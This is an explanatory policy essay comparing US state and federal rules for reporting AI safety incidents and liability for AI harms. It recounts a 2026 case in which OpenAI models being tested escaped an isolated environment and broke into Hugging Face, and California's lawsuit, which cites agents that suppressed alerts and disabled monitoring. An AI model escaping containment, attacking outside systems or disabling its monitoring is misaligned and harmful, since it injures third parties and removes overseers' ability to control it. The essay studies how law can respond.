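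Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act urgently to prevent substantial harm. The FDA publishes many of the reports, so a hospital can look up a device before buying it.

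Both systems record near misses, which are much more common than disasters. If one in 300 containment failures leads to serious harm, a regulator that is told only about serious harm will miss an average of 299 warnings for each report it receives.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier AI laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act would cover more events than the state laws do. The table draws on Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state laws.

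| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights or gains unauthorised access to them | Reportable if it leads to death or bodily injury | Reportable without any harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it leads to death or bodily injury | Reportable without any harm |
| Outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same |
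| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |

The federal draft of June 2026 had a 15-day deadline and left out deception. The sponsors added deception and shortened the deadline before they introduced the bill in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomed the change. A rival proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days and let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

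California's law is already in force. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, an incident report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

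The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must be anonymous and leave out trade secrets and security details. This protects companies that report, but the section doesn't require the office to warn other developers about a weakness they may share. That kind of failure led to the TWA crash. NASA can describe a pilot's mistake without identifying the pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might identify the company from almost any useful detail.

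The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. That is a large sum for a start-up, but for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the daily fine would be less than 2 percent of daily revenue.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The threshold for an order is much higher than for a report, so officials might learn of a loss of control within three days and still have no power under the Act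 to suspend the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead attacked the systems surrounding the test, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out. Booth writes that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

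California officials said this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though most people would call it a serious loss of control. The table above shows why. Nobody was known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other possible ground for a report was the rule on deception, which requires proof of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

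A shorter deadline would not have changed this. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and their 72-hour deadlines apply only to events that meet a similar definition. The FRONTIER Act probably would have required a report, because it counts a loss of control as an incident even if no one is injured.

The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required incident reports within 72 hours. It counted as an incident a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047, Pho reports. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

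In Europe, the code of practice that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. This deadline may not have applied, because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers models in testing.

#### California's lawsuit

Since SB 53 didn't require a report, state officials relied on general laws. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, which lets a court stop conduct that endangers the public. California cities and counties had earlier used public nuisance law against lead paint makers.

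California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If none of those incidents hurt anyone, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them.

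A harder case arose in October, when OpenAI disclosed the discovery that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the complaint cites this too. The discovery comes closer to SB 53's rule on deception, but the developer is the first to judge whether the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

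OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but could reach $2.5 billion if the court counted each of a million users who saw a misleading promise. The order to change practices may matter more, since it could impose safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the developer. The FRONTIER Act would displace California's rules on incident reports but preserve laws that apply to everyone, so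 it would probably still allow this kind of suit.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The most direct improvement would be to require developers to report losses of control even when they cause no injury. The state would then need a minimum threshold to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent opening the wrong file during a test. One workable threshold would be any unauthorised access to a system outside the company, or any case in which an agent disabled its monitoring.

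### Proving who caused the harm

Hugging Face would have an unusually simple claim for damages. It has records of the attack, OpenAI has admitted that its models carried it out, and the models were not acting on a customer's instructions. American hacking law generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, which is hard to show if no person chose the target. But Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent because it failed to take reasonable care. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

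Hugging Face would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also relies on warnings about AI cyberattacks that OpenAI itself made over nearly ten years. Developers that investigate a danger therefore produce evidence that people may later use to sue them, and they would have less to disclose if they did not investigate. Selbst expects company lawyers to discourage candid impact assessments for the same reason. American aviation law reduces this problem by barring the use of accident investigators' reports in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. Legislators could give AI incident reports similar protection without protecting the conduct the reports describe.

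Other harms would be much harder to trace. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model, another removes its safeguards, a third hosts the modified version, and a criminal uses it to plan an attack. Each company can blame the others, and a court may treat the crime as breaking the causal link between the first developer and the harm.

Even if the court accepts that the model helped, the victim normally has to show that it more likely than not made the difference. Imagine 100 similar groups, of which 10 would succeed without the model and 15 succeed with it. The model accounts for 5 of the 15 successes, or 33 percent. If nobody can tell which five, every victim fails the test. In general, if p₀ is the chance of success without the model and p₁ the chance with it, the probability that the model made the difference in a successful attack is

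(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁,

which exceeds one half only if p₁ is more than twice p₀. A developer could therefore increase successful attacks by 90 percent and owe nothing. Courts could instead award each victim a third of their losses in the example above. California's Supreme Court accepted a related idea in 1980, when it let women harmed by the drug DES recover from manufacturers according to market share because they could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took.

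### Strict liability, insurance and losses no company can pay

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. It also lets courts presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive compensates only individuals, not companies such as Hugging Face, and it covers only products that someone has put on the market or into service.

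In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability. Developers know most about their models, so they can best judge which precautions are worth the cost. Opponents can reply that strict liability would make developers pay for crimes they had taken every reasonable step to prevent, and might stop some of them from publishing useful models.

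Neither rule deters a company from risking more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would save the public far more than it cost, but the company would lose $150 million a year by adopting it.

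Weil proposes to make up the difference through extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. The missing amount here is $950 million a year. If a minor accident from the same weakness has a one in ten chance of happening each year, the court would have to add $9.5 billion to the damages each time. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case he has in mind, since it did limited damage but exposed a serious weakness. The extra damages would be hard to set because the judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the accident did $10 million of damage, that ratio would allow about $90 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $9.5 billion.

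Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for part of the risk before any harm occurs. An insurer can inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less if they are good. But without past losses to study, it has little basis for setting a price. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI liabilities.

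American nuclear operators face a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more. The insurance and contributions together cover about $16 billion, and the operators' liability stops there. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others, and a similar pool could give AI developers the same reason. But $16 billion would cover only 1.6 percent of the trillion-dollar loss in the example.

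In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure losses that private insurers won't cover and charge developers a fee based on risk. A panel of experts, including some from the developers, would estimate the risk. A developer would pay more for a dangerous model even if nothing went wrong. The fee would be only as accurate as the estimate, and a developer that could pass it on to customers might prefer paying it to delaying a release.
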